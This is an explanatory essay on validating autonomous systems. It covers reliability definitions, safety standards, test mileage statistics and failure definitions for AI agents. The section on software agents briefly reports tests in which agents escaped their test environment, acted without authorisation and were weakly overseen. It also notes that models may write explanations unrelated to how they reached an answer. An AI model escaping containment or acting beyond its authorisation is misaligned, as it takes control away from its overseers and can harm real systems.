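# Validating autonomous systems: defining reliability, reconstructing decisions, supervision and liability

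## What validation means, and the four questions it leaves open

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, drones that inspect mines, robots that patrol nuclear plants and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The builders of such a system cannot list every situation it will meet, so they cannot test it in all of them. Validation means showing that the system is nevertheless fit for its real use.

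In *IEEE Software*, Ebert and Weyrich (2019) pose four open questions about validating autonomous systems. How should engineers define the reliability of such a system? How can people trace and judge its decisions afterwards? How should people supervise it? How should the law define liability when it fails?

### Automation and autonomy, verification and validation

A washing machine is automated because it fills, washes, rinses and spins in an order its engineers fixed, whatever is in the drum. A robot vacuum cleaner has a degree of autonomy because it works out its own route around chairs its makers never saw. Ebert and Weyrich likewise distinguish an automated system, which follows a sequence engineers worked out beforehand, from an autonomous one, which governs its own course to reach a goal. They treat the transition as gradual, with five steps from "assisted" to "fully automated".

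Car engineers use a similar scale. Levels 3 to 5 of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) cover the automated driving system, the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within stated conditions. SAE, a society of engineers, avoids the word "autonomous" for cars. An engineer told SAE Update (2022) that it is a "deprecated term" and can mislead people.

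NASA's systems engineering guidance describes verification as proving that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation as showing that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. Engineers often run similar tests for both. The software engineer Barry Boehm summarized the difference in 1984 with two questions, which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation.

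A kettle's specification may require it to switch off within ten seconds of boiling, which testers can verify with a stopwatch. They need validation to find out whether someone with a weak grip can pour from it safely. A kettle can meet the timing requirement and still scald people because nobody included grip strength in the specification.

The unwritten part is much larger for autonomous systems. In April 2024, safety engineers and researchers, including some from Waymo, NVIDIA and the US accident investigator NTSB, met at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl. Their report, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), argues that specifications may be incomplete or inconsistent, and that tests derived from them inherit these defects.

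### How a driverless car turns sensor data into action

Suppose that a woman with an umbrella steps off the kerb thirty metres ahead of a driverless car. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) record the scene, and the car works out its own position, usually against a detailed map. Four stages follow in the classical design that Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe:

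1. Perception turns the sensor data into objects with a type, a position and a speed. Here the result should be a pedestrian, thirty metres away, crossing at walking pace.
2. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. She may carry on, or see the car and stop.
3. Planning generates a trajectory for the car, a path together with the speed along it, that is safe and comfortable given those forecasts.
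4. Control converts the trajectory into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

Separate modules have a practical advantage for anyone who investigates a failure. If the car hits the woman, engineers can look at the output of each stage and see whether perception missed her or planning ignored her. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026)

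, a comparison of the two designs, makes the same point: attributing a failure to one part is considerably easier in a modular system.

Using separate modules also has drawbacks. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that engineers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that prediction may produce forecasts the planner cannot use. Developers have therefore moved towards end-to-end learning, training the whole system together on the final driving behaviour. Tesla went furthest. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network that turns camera input into vehicle controls.

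Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has kept more structure in its driving system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which learned models fuse the sensor data, predict what other road users will do and generate the car's trajectory. The models also output explicit objects and road features that engineers can inspect, and a separate onboard layer checks each proposed trajectory. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the company kept this structure because it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system makes decisions. The checking layer is itself "AI-based", though it applies hard limits from physics and traffic law.

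So perception, prediction and planning are now largely learned in both companies' cars, and in Tesla's, control is learned too. Developers typically train the network first to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations, then refine it by reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as wider safety margins, often in simulated emergencies. They choose the data, the rewards and the structure of the network, but they do not write a rule telling the car to give way to a woman with an umbrella, so an inspector will not find one in the code.

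### The operational design domain

An autonomous driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the developer designed it. Mobility Engineering's *New Best Practice Establishes Commonly Defined Terms, Conceptual Framework for ADS ODD* summarizes these as when, where and under what conditions the vehicle can operate. An ODD might cover certain districts of a city, roads below a given speed limit, and any weather except snow. In Austin, Texas, Waymo began inside a fixed boundary and widened it as operating data confirmed the system's performance there.

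The ODD makes validation manageable but limits what validation proves. A buyer can learn little about how a vehicle will perform on icy lanes from its failure rate on dry, mapped streets. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, observe that many deployed systems are reliable only within an ODD, and they regard this as sensible engineering. The Dagstuhl participants were less comfortable with current practice. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that companies specify their ODDs inconsistently, and that the field has no common understanding of how much risk is acceptable when a vehicle leaves its ODD, for example when snow starts to fall mid-journey.

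### What Ebert and Weyrich found wanting

Ebert and Weyrich sort test methods along two axes. The first runs from manual to automatic, which matters because testers must repeat work after every software update. The second runs from white box to black box, terms they use for the transparency of the test method itself. A black-box method gives no insight into how it works or how much it has covered. Software engineers normally use the same terms for whether a tester can see the code.

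The article also rates ten methods with a plus, a zero or a minus. Five of them show the pattern.

| Method | What testers do | Coverage | Effectiveness | Efficiency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function test | Test sensing, decision and action separately | 0 | + | + | Insufficient for a complete system |
| Simulation | Run software, sometimes with real parts, in a modelled world | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tests only known scenarios |
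| Fault injection | Force faults into the hardware and watch the response | – | + | – | Requires detailed knowledge of the system |
| Brute-force driving | Drive the finished car in real traffic and record everything | 0 | + | – | Mostly redundant cases, unclear coverage |
| Intelligent validation | Use software to generate and select test cases | + | + | + | High set-up effort, few available tools |

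Function tests can show that a car recognises pedestrians and brakes for those it recognises, but not whether it stops in time for one half hidden behind a van. Brute-force driving tests the whole system at once in the real world, but most kilometres repeat what earlier ones showed, and nobody can say which situations are still missing. It also produces unwieldy amounts of data, since a single stereo camera generates 100 gigabytes per kilometre.

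Only intelligent validation gets a plus in all three columns. The ratings are the authors' own judgement, not measurements, and they develop the top-rated approach themselves. Their version for software updates finds the changed module, builds a model of the whole system from models of its components, and traces where the change could cause trouble, so that testers need not start from scratch. A later restatement, InfoQ's *Validation of Autonomous Systems*, adds a comparison of rules. Software extracts the rules that a system appears to follow and compares them with target rules drawn from laws, human expertise, ethics guidelines and simulations. The authors concede that extracted rules are typically hard to understand. The method also requires somebody to have settled the target rules already, and settling them is much of the problem in difficult traffic situations.

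Ebert and Weyrich end by arguing that, to earn trust, autonomous systems need a level of quality "at least one order of magnitude higher" than systems that humans operate, meaning at least ten times better. They do not derive the figure or say what to count, and ten times fewer deaths is a very different target from ten times fewer minor collisions. In December 2025, Waymo reported a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes, which would meet the target on that measure.

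Regulators have set a lower bar in the rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026, which require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). One of them, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is still in a waiting period and will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating parties object within six months, according to the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. The motoring federation FIA warned against treating the rules as "the definitive validation of this technology" and said that operational experience would be the true test (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

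### Why assurance remains unresolved

The open environment is the most obvious difficulty. Nebot and Berrio Perez call the space of possible driving situations effectively unbounded, with a long tail of rare ones. Some are hard to imagine beforehand. Farrell and colleagues give the example of a system that mistakes a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus for a pedestrian crossing the road. The world also changes after training, as when a city installs a new kind of street furniture. Accuracy figures come from collected data, and nobody can guarantee that those data represent the streets where the car will drive.

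Engineers have built models of how hardware and conventional software fail, based on the physical laws that govern hardware and the logical laws that govern software. They use these models to decide what to test. For learned models, Troubitsyna and colleagues write, "we as yet lack a theory of their operation" good enough to support validation. Simple error counts are a poor substitute, because an accuracy score can give the same weight to a harmless error and a dangerous one. A car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign loses a few seconds, while one that mistakes it for a 30 mph limit may drive straight into crossing traffic.

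The software also changes after release. Waymo describes a continuous cycle in which automated tools flag poor driving, engineers retrain the models, and the company validates the new version before deploying it. This should make the cars better, but it makes the statistics harder to interpret, because miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. The Dagstuhl participants noted that a manufacturer may want to discount a crash by arguing that the next software build has fixed the fault. If the new build differs enough to justify that, it is hard to see why the old build's crash-free miles should still count.

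Thirty specialists met at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands in June 2024, and their report, dated 25 June 2026, states that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". Farrell and colleagues base the discussion on eleven case studies, from hospital triage to underwater pipe inspection. Machine learning is "not central" in eight of them, so neural networks cannot account for all of the difficulty. In a project on robots that grasp space debris, engineers wrote twenty requirements, and some that looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

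The participants also lacked an agreed way to combine proofs, simulations and physical tests into one convincing argument, which engineers call a safety case. Their roadmap places shared benchmarks and standard terminology within ten years and broad regulatory acceptance more than twenty years away. Their assessment concerns methods of proof across many fields, and none of the eleven cases is a commercial taxi fleet. A particular fleet could drive well before anyone has a general method for proving that it will, so the timetable need not conflict with the 200 million driverless miles that Waymo had passed by August 2026.

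### How the four questions depend on one another

Ebert and Weyrich describe an accident in which the driver of an automated vehicle had a heart attack and could no longer supervise it. The vehicle kept going and killed a mother and child "as it tried to avoid colliding with a tree". They don't give a place or date for the accident.

Suppose the family sues the manufacturer. Before the court can assign liability, it needs a reconstruction that shows whether the software detected the two people, and whether it selected a path around the tree or merely followed the lane. The phrase "tried to avoid" implies a choice, and showing that there was one requires recorded data. Farrell and colleagues want engineers to make actions traceable to the components that produced them, partly because investigations and damages claims depend on it.

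A reconstruction establishes the sequence of events, but a court also needs a standard of conduct to call any of those events an error. Ebert and Weyrich suggest that hitting the tree would have spared the bystanders, though it might have killed the driver, and the driver's family may disagree that this was the right choice. The UN's competent human driver is one possible standard. Troubitsyna and colleagues think such a reference driver might work for evaluating a system after an incident, but they doubt that anyone can model one completely enough to approve a system before release.

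Competent drivers still have accidents, so any standard based on their driving must define reliability by saying which outcomes count as failures and how rare those failures must be. Supervision needs the same definition, because a person or a runtime monitor (software that checks the system as it operates) needs a criterion for when behaviour has gone wrong in order to step in. In the heart-attack case, the human supervisor was the part that failed, which makes it harder to decide who should pay.

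Counting failures in turn depends on a standard of conduct, because someone has to decide which crashes were the system's fault. If manufacturers were free to attribute crashes to other drivers, they could lower their published failure rates without changing their software.

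## Competing definitions of reliability and safety

Engineers have to define failure before they can count failures. They usually start from a definition that predates driverless cars, in which reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function under stated conditions for a stated time. If T is the time of the first failure, reliability over a period t is R(t) = P(T > t). For a system that fails at a constant rate λ, this becomes R(t) = exp(−λt).

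If the driving software in a delivery van fails once every 100,000 miles on average, the van has a 99.99% chance of finishing a ten-mile trip without a software failure and about a 61% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one.

A water pump fits this definition well. Its function is to deliver a certain flow, its maker can print the permitted temperatures on the casing, and pumps wear out in similar ways. Every part of the definition is hard to apply to a driverless car. Driving well includes arriving, hitting nobody, obeying traffic law and leaving room for others, and these goals can conflict. For example, drivers sometimes have to cross a solid line to let an ambulance through, and a car that never breaks a rule would fail to do so.

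The operational design domain supplies the stated conditions, but someone or something has to keep the system within them. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that people have often done this, as when a pilot keeps an aircraft out of extreme weather. A driverless car has to detect for itself that it is raining heavily when the forecast was for sun. Other departures from the domain are harder to detect than rain. If the training data contained too few people in yellow clothing, the network might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

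The formula also assumes a constant failure rate λ, but every software update may change that rate. Applying the formula to a whole fleet further assumes that cars fail independently. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that a defective update, a power cut or an overloaded phone network could affect hundreds of cars at once, because the same automated driver controls them all. A fleet's average safety record can therefore be excellent until many cars fail together for the first time.

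### Safe but useless, reliable but unsafe

A system can be safe or reliable without being both. A driverless car locked in a garage is safe because it never hits anyone, but its reliability as transport is zero. Tesla programmed a driving feature to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The software worked as intended, but the company had to recall it as a safety defect.

A car that stops whenever it is unsure may protect its passengers while endangering others. Koopman and Widen report that emergency services in San Francisco logged at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count that the fire department later raised to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases harmed a person, but blocking a fire engine delays its response. Stopping can also cause crashes. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) warns that braking suddenly when the connection is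 lost could cause enough rear-end collisions to make remotely driven cars a net danger.

Developers have an incentive to make a car too cautious if they count only collisions, and reckless if they count only completed trips. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, engineers and a legal scholar in Germany, describe the same tension in terms of mobility. They write that a vehicle can reduce risk by being overly cautious, but people then lose much of the reason for having it (*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, 2025). The new UN regulation has a separate provision on unreasonable disruption of traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

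### What the standards and rules require

Engineers and regulators use at least seven definitions of "safe enough". The definitions differ as much in who judges safety as in how strict they are.

| Definition | Who decides | What they assess | What counts as failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Manufacturer, appealing to society's moral standards | Injury risk from malfunctions | A hazard that still poses unreasonable risk |
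| ISO 21448 | Manufacturer, on the same basis | Injury risk from working equipment that is not good enough | Unreasonable risk from a gap in the specification or the technology |
| UL 4600 | Author of the safety case | Risk of the whole vehicle, including property damage | Risk above the level the safety case accepts |
| Positive risk balance | Licensing authority, or the company making the claim | Harm compared with human driving | More harm than comparable human driving |
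| UN rules | Approval authority, or the manufacturer where it certifies its own cars | Safety case, audits, tests and monitoring | Less safety than a competent and careful driver provides |
| British draft principles | Transport Secretary | Driving behaviour, then yearly fleet performance | Behaviour below that of a careful and competent driver |
| Ten times better | No regulator named by its proponents | Unspecified | Less than a tenfold improvement |

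ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context under "valid societal moral concepts". The definition includes no method for a manufacturer to find out what society accepts. Koopman and Widen write that, in practice, companies list hazards and reduce the risk from each until it seems tolerable, with no explicit duty to add up the remaining risks. A thousand unrelated hazards that each injure someone once in a billion miles would together injure someone once in a million miles.

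ISO 26262 covers faults such as a loose camera cable, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from incomplete specifications or the limits of the technology, such as a working camera blinded by a low sun. Under ISO 21448, developers shrink the set of unknown dangerous scenarios until the remaining risk is reasonable. The standard assumes they can do this before release, which Koopman and Widen doubt because of the long tail of rare hazards.

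UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, is broader. It strongly recommends summing the risk of the whole vehicle, and it counts damage to property, the environment and animals. It also leaves the definition of acceptable risk to whoever writes the safety case. This suits a standard that covers many kinds of vehicle, but a developer could choose a lenient definition and then meet it.

**Positive risk balance** defines safety by comparison instead of by society's moral concepts. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving wrote in 2017 that licensing was unjustifiable without "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". An older French criterion translates as "overall at least as good". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) discusses both criteria. It estimates a system's risk by multiplying each scenario's frequency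 by the chance of a crash and the severity of the result, then adding up the results for every scenario in the system's design domain.

Human driving is a difficult benchmark because death rates vary by country and type of road. Koopman and Widen cite about one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in Britain, so a car that matched the American average would have about two and a half times the British death rate per mile. Within Pennsylvania, the rate varies about fivefold between the safest and the most dangerous type of road. Human averages also include drunk drivers and old cars without automatic emergency braking.

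The age of the cars makes possible what they call a risk subsidy. Suppose ordinary cars have 100 crashes over some distance, new cars with emergency braking have 70 when people drive them, and the same new cars have 90 when the computer drives. The company can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than average, even though its computer crashes 29% more often than a person in the same car. Something like this may already have happened with a supervised driving feature. A 2023 analysis by Goodall, which they cite, estimated that early adopters crashed 11% more often with the feature on than off.

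A vehicle can have a poor risk balance without posing an "unreasonable risk" as the term is used in American recalls. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The streets would be more dangerous than today's, but investigators might find no particular defect that would justify a recall.

**The competent and careful driver** is a baseline that excludes drunk drivers. Under UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU's 2022 rules, as Nolte and colleagues explain, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than in "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The UN rules of June 2026 keep this comparison but set no number for it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft global rule, calls the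 safety case the rule's "center of gravity" and finds no quantitative performance requirements. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on the phrase. Each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the concept, and could model a reference driver, assess behaviours, or do both. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American carmakers' association, supported ratifying the global rule but complained that this standard defines no baseline and no way to demonstrate equivalence. It also objected to the unqualified requirement that driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions", since sensors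 have blind spots and cars need distance to stop. The complaint about the baseline seems right, because two authorities could read the same safety case, imagine different drivers and reach opposite decisions.

Britain has gone further in describing what a careful and competent driver does. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for a statement of safety principles meant to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. The government published ten draft principles for consultation on 17 June 2026, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reports that the final statement should go before Parliament in 2027.

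The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, not above them. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured that standard and 39% opposed it. The government also rejected a numerical target, because early British deployments will be too small to show statistically whether a fleet has met one. Assessors would instead look for behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark, a driver good enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners.

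The weakest step in the British approach is officials' reasoning that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. An examiner could watch a car handle roundabouts and cyclists for weeks without seeing the rare situation in which it does something no competent human would do. The Act's yearly review of fleet performance may reveal such behaviour, but only after the cars are on the road.

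**Ten times better** is Ebert and Weyrich's proposal. Koopman and Widen give a reason for it that Ebert and Weyrich did not, which is that a margin of ten or more would make small errors in the human baseline unimportant. If an analyst used the wrong kind of road for the baseline and overestimated human risk by a factor of five, a car that looked ten times safer would still be twice as safe. They also note that this margin demands much better driving than a true positive balance requires. The public may want even more. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues in which a car four to five times as safe as a human driver was merely tolerable, and broad acceptance required a hundredfold improvement.

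### Why a better average may not be enough

Koopman and Widen accept that a fleet must do no more harm overall than human drivers, but they argue that it can pass that test and still be unacceptable. In one of their deliberately extreme examples, a fleet halves road deaths, but every person it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus.

An average can hide a transfer of risk to people who gain nothing from the technology. Of the 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. This is weak evidence of unfairness, because the Tenderloin also gets unusually many emergency calls, which give robotaxis more chances to obstruct fire engines there. But a citywide crash rate would not show this concentration, whether or not it is unfair.

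Under negligence law, courts judge each act separately. Koopman and Widen write that saving a thousand lives does not entitle a person to commit one homicide, and they want the same rule to apply to a computer that runs a red light. They would also count crashes for which someone else is legally at fault. For example, robotaxis that brake for no visible reason might be rear-ended twice as often as human drivers, with the driver behind at fault every time.

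Other failures may never enter the crash statistics. Robotaxis have dragged fallen power lines and emergency tape down a street, and one drove through a construction zone into wet concrete. Koopman and Widen therefore want to define safety as meeting a set of constraints that includes positive risk balance. Koopman later listed eight, including defensive driving, obeying road rules and avoiding any substantive increase in risk for any identifiable group. Doing very well on one constraint cannot make up for violating another.

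Nolte and colleagues also want to look beyond physical harm, but they think existing definitions already allow it. The general risk standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and those objectives could include mobility or legality. They would weigh these values against one another. The disagreement is about more than vocabulary, because weighing lets enough extra mobility justify some extra risk to pedestrians, which treating pedestrian risk as a constraint would rule out.

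The usual objection to extra conditions is that they take time to meet, and people die on the roads in the meantime. In 2017, Kalra and Groves popularised the argument that a car 10% safer than human drivers should already be in use. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so a 10% improvement across all driving would save about 4,000 lives a year. In *Automated vehicles*, the British government similarly expects a standard above "careful and competent" to delay deployment and its safety benefits.

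We can test both positions on a hypothetical city with 100 road deaths a year. System A could take over all driving now, while System B protects pedestrians better but needs two more years of work.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 75 | 8 | 25 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 | 17 |
| Cyclists | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 45 |

System A has a positive risk balance by a wide margin, but it fails Koopman and Widen's test because pedestrian deaths double. It would probably also fail the British draft, under which vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", although the draft doesn't define how large an increase is disproportionate. Under the older UN wording, which compares overall risk, System A could pass if careful drivers would have caused more than 50 deaths.

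Using A until B is available would save 140 people over two years, nearly all of them in cars, but 40 more pedestrians would die. Waiting for B without using A would therefore mean 100 more deaths overall. Either choice is hard to defend to the families of the people who would die because of it.

But a new fleet would drive only a small share of a city's miles at first. If A drove 1% of them during those two years, and deaths were proportional to miles, waiting would lead to one more death. The case against waiting is therefore weakest while a fleet is small, which is also when developers can most easily change the design. The city might also allow A only on motorways, where there are few pedestrians. The table also doesn't match Waymo's record so far. By the company's figures to January 2025, its fleet had 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers.

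### Units of exposure

A failure rate also needs a denominator, and the choice can change who looks safer. Road safety statistics normally use miles. Airliner certification uses flight hours, and engineers have to show that a catastrophic failure condition will occur less than about once in a billion hours.

Converting the road figure from miles to hours does not make it comparable to the airliner target, because the target covers a single failure condition in the aircraft's systems, while the road figure covers deaths from every cause, including drunk drivers. At an average of 25 mph, one death per 74 million miles is one death per three million hours, so a direct comparison would make cars look hundreds of times worse than aircraft.

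Engineers rate equipment that mostly sits idle, such as an emergency shutdown system in a chemical plant, by failures per demand. For a car, a demand might be an emergency that requires hard braking. The rate per demand doesn't measure how well the car avoids such emergencies. Suppose two cars each fail in one emergency out of a thousand, but one keeps its distance and meets an emergency every 1,000 miles, while the other follows closely and meets one every 200 miles. Both have the same failure rate per demand, but the cautious car crashes every million miles and the other every 200,000.

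Koopman argues that harm per person is the figure that matters for public health, because cheap robotaxis could increase traffic and draw passengers from safer buses and trains. If deaths per mile fell by 20% and people travelled 50% more miles by car, deaths would rise by 20%. The extra trips would also benefit the people who take them, so a rise in deaths per person would not be enough to show that a city was worse off.

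Event counts can mislead when they aren't adjusted for miles driven. Pan, Hong and Xie studied 479 events from Californian road tests between December 2017 and November 2019 in which cars from four companies left autonomous mode (*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, 2026). Ranking the companies by raw counts gave a different order from ranking them by events per mile. Events per mile is still a questionable measure of reliability, because handing over to the test driver may have been the right thing to do.

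### Failure in software agents

A car that hits a wall has clearly failed, but Pan and colleagues find no agreed definition of failure for software agents, which might book travel, pay invoices or repair code. They argue that the definition has to cover unacceptable methods as well as wrong results. For example, checking only that an agent paid the right supplier the right amount would miss that it had opened confidential staff files to check the bank details.

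They go further and count a correct answer as a failure if the agent reached it by invalid reasoning. There is a good case for this, because an agent that guesses correctly once may guess wrong the next time. But the rule is difficult to apply, because evaluators rely on the reasoning that a model writes out. The authors acknowledge that the model may write a fluent explanation after the fact that has little to do with how it got the answer.

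One definition of reliability includes an agent noticing that its reasoning lacks support and stopping or asking a person. Like a car that stops whenever it is unsure, such an agent can avoid errors by leaving work undone. Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks, declines 40, completes 57 correctly and gets three wrong. It avoided error in 97% of all tasks, succeeded in 95% of those it attempted, and completed 57% of the total correctly. If all 40 refusals were sensible, 97% is a fair description of its reliability, but an agent that declined everything would score 100% on the same measure. Someone therefore has to judge which refusals were justified, and a buyer needs to see the number of refusals separately.

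It is also unclear how many failures an incident contains. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network or governance around it. They apply these levels to cybersecurity tests in which agents got out of their test environment and affected real systems. The agents found a way out, continued when they should have stopped, acted without authorisation, and were weakly overseen. An analyst could record such an incident as one failure, as four, or as one for each system affected.

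Sometimes a system goes wrong even though no single part has failed. In another of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

The denominator of a failure rate is just as unsettled. It might be tasks, hours of work on tasks, or tool calls, which are the individual requests an agent makes to other software. Three failures in 100 tasks is a rate of 3% per task, but if the agent makes 50 tool calls per task, it is 0.06% per call. An agent that made needless calls would lower this rate further. Tasks also vary in size, from a short email to a week of programming. Developers rarely publish any of these totals, so outsiders can usually count incidents but cannot calculate a rate.

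An average success rate is also a poor measure of reliability over repeated use. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of completing the same task correctly eight times in a row, if its errors are independent. Most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so Pan and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by its expected severity. The evidence goes out of date quickly, so they want developers to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or permission policy changes.

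## How much operation it takes to prove that failures are rare

Suppose an office has agreed what counts as a failure for its software agent, and the agent then pays 300 invoices without one. The agent may be very reliable, or it may have been lucky. If each invoice independently had a 1% chance of failure, the chance of 300 payments without a failure would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The office can therefore reject a failure rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence.

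The same calculation works for miles. If a car has a probability p of a fatal failure in each mile, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very close to e^(−pn). A tester who wants 95% confidence needs a distance over which a car with failure rate p would stay clean only 5% of the time:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/p

A system has to run without failure for about three times the average distance between failures that the test is meant to prove. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013, or one every 92 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would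 take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Here, 95% confidence means that a fleet at least as deadly as human drivers would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. It does not mean that the fleet has a 95% chance of being safe, so someone who already had strong reasons to think the cars were dangerous could reasonably still think so.

The distance depends on what the tester wants to show. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, 64 million miles would be enough, while 99% confidence would take 422 million. Using the lower British death rate as the benchmark raises the distance at 95% confidence to 575 million miles. Less serious events take far fewer miles to study because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock calculate that matching the human rate of reported injuries would take 3.9 million miles without one, and matching the rate of reported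 crashes would take 1.6 million.

### What one death does to the result

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of passing the 275-million-mile test. The chance is 9% for a fleet that is 20% safer and 22% for one that is twice as safe. Even a fleet that is ten times safer has only about a 75% chance.

If one person dies during the test, the tester has to count the chance of one death as well as the chance of none. The condition becomes e^(−pn)(1 + pn) = 0.05, so pn ≈ 4.74 and the required distance is 435 million miles. If the test stopped at 275 million miles with one death, the tester could claim only that the fleet's rate was below 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 58% above the human rate. A second death would raise the required distance to 578 million miles.

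Extending a test after a death makes it easier for a fleet to pass without being safer than human drivers. Suppose a regulator passes a fleet if it has no deaths in the first 275 million miles, or no more than one in 435 million. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets two attempts. The regulator therefore has to set the rule before the test begins.

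Showing that a fleet is modestly safer than human drivers takes far longer. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause about 54 deaths, and a fleet 20% safer would cause about 43. A count that averages 43 commonly varies by six or seven through chance, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. Kalra and Paddock find that 5 billion miles would give an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer. An 80% chance would require 11 billion miles.

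The distance required grows roughly with the square of the precision, so halving the improvement to be detected makes the test about four times longer. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the hundred cars.

Even these distances are optimistic, because they are based on a known, fixed human death rate. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars got better, so a fleet that beat the human rate at the start of a long test might not beat it at the end. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove safety through test driving alone and need other kinds of evidence.

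### The older result from aviation

Software engineers faced this problem long before anyone tested driverless taxis. Two 1993 papers argued that testing could not show that software meets the billion-hour target for airliners.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, and one failure would still give only a crude estimate of the rate.

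Because software improves during testing, engineers could extrapolate the trend to estimate its future reliability. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input had dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six successive versions as programmers removed bugs. The trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. The later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed.

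Another reply is to run several programs, written by separate teams, and use the output that most of them agree on. The probability that several programs fail together is the product of their individual failure probabilities, but only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that confirming independence at such low failure rates would itself take an impossible amount of testing.

They allow an exception for a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test per input, which could meet the target in about 16 months of testing. An emergency shutdown system might come close to this, but a flight control system processes ten or more inputs a second and its testers can't slow it down. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful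 case, but probably not in every case.

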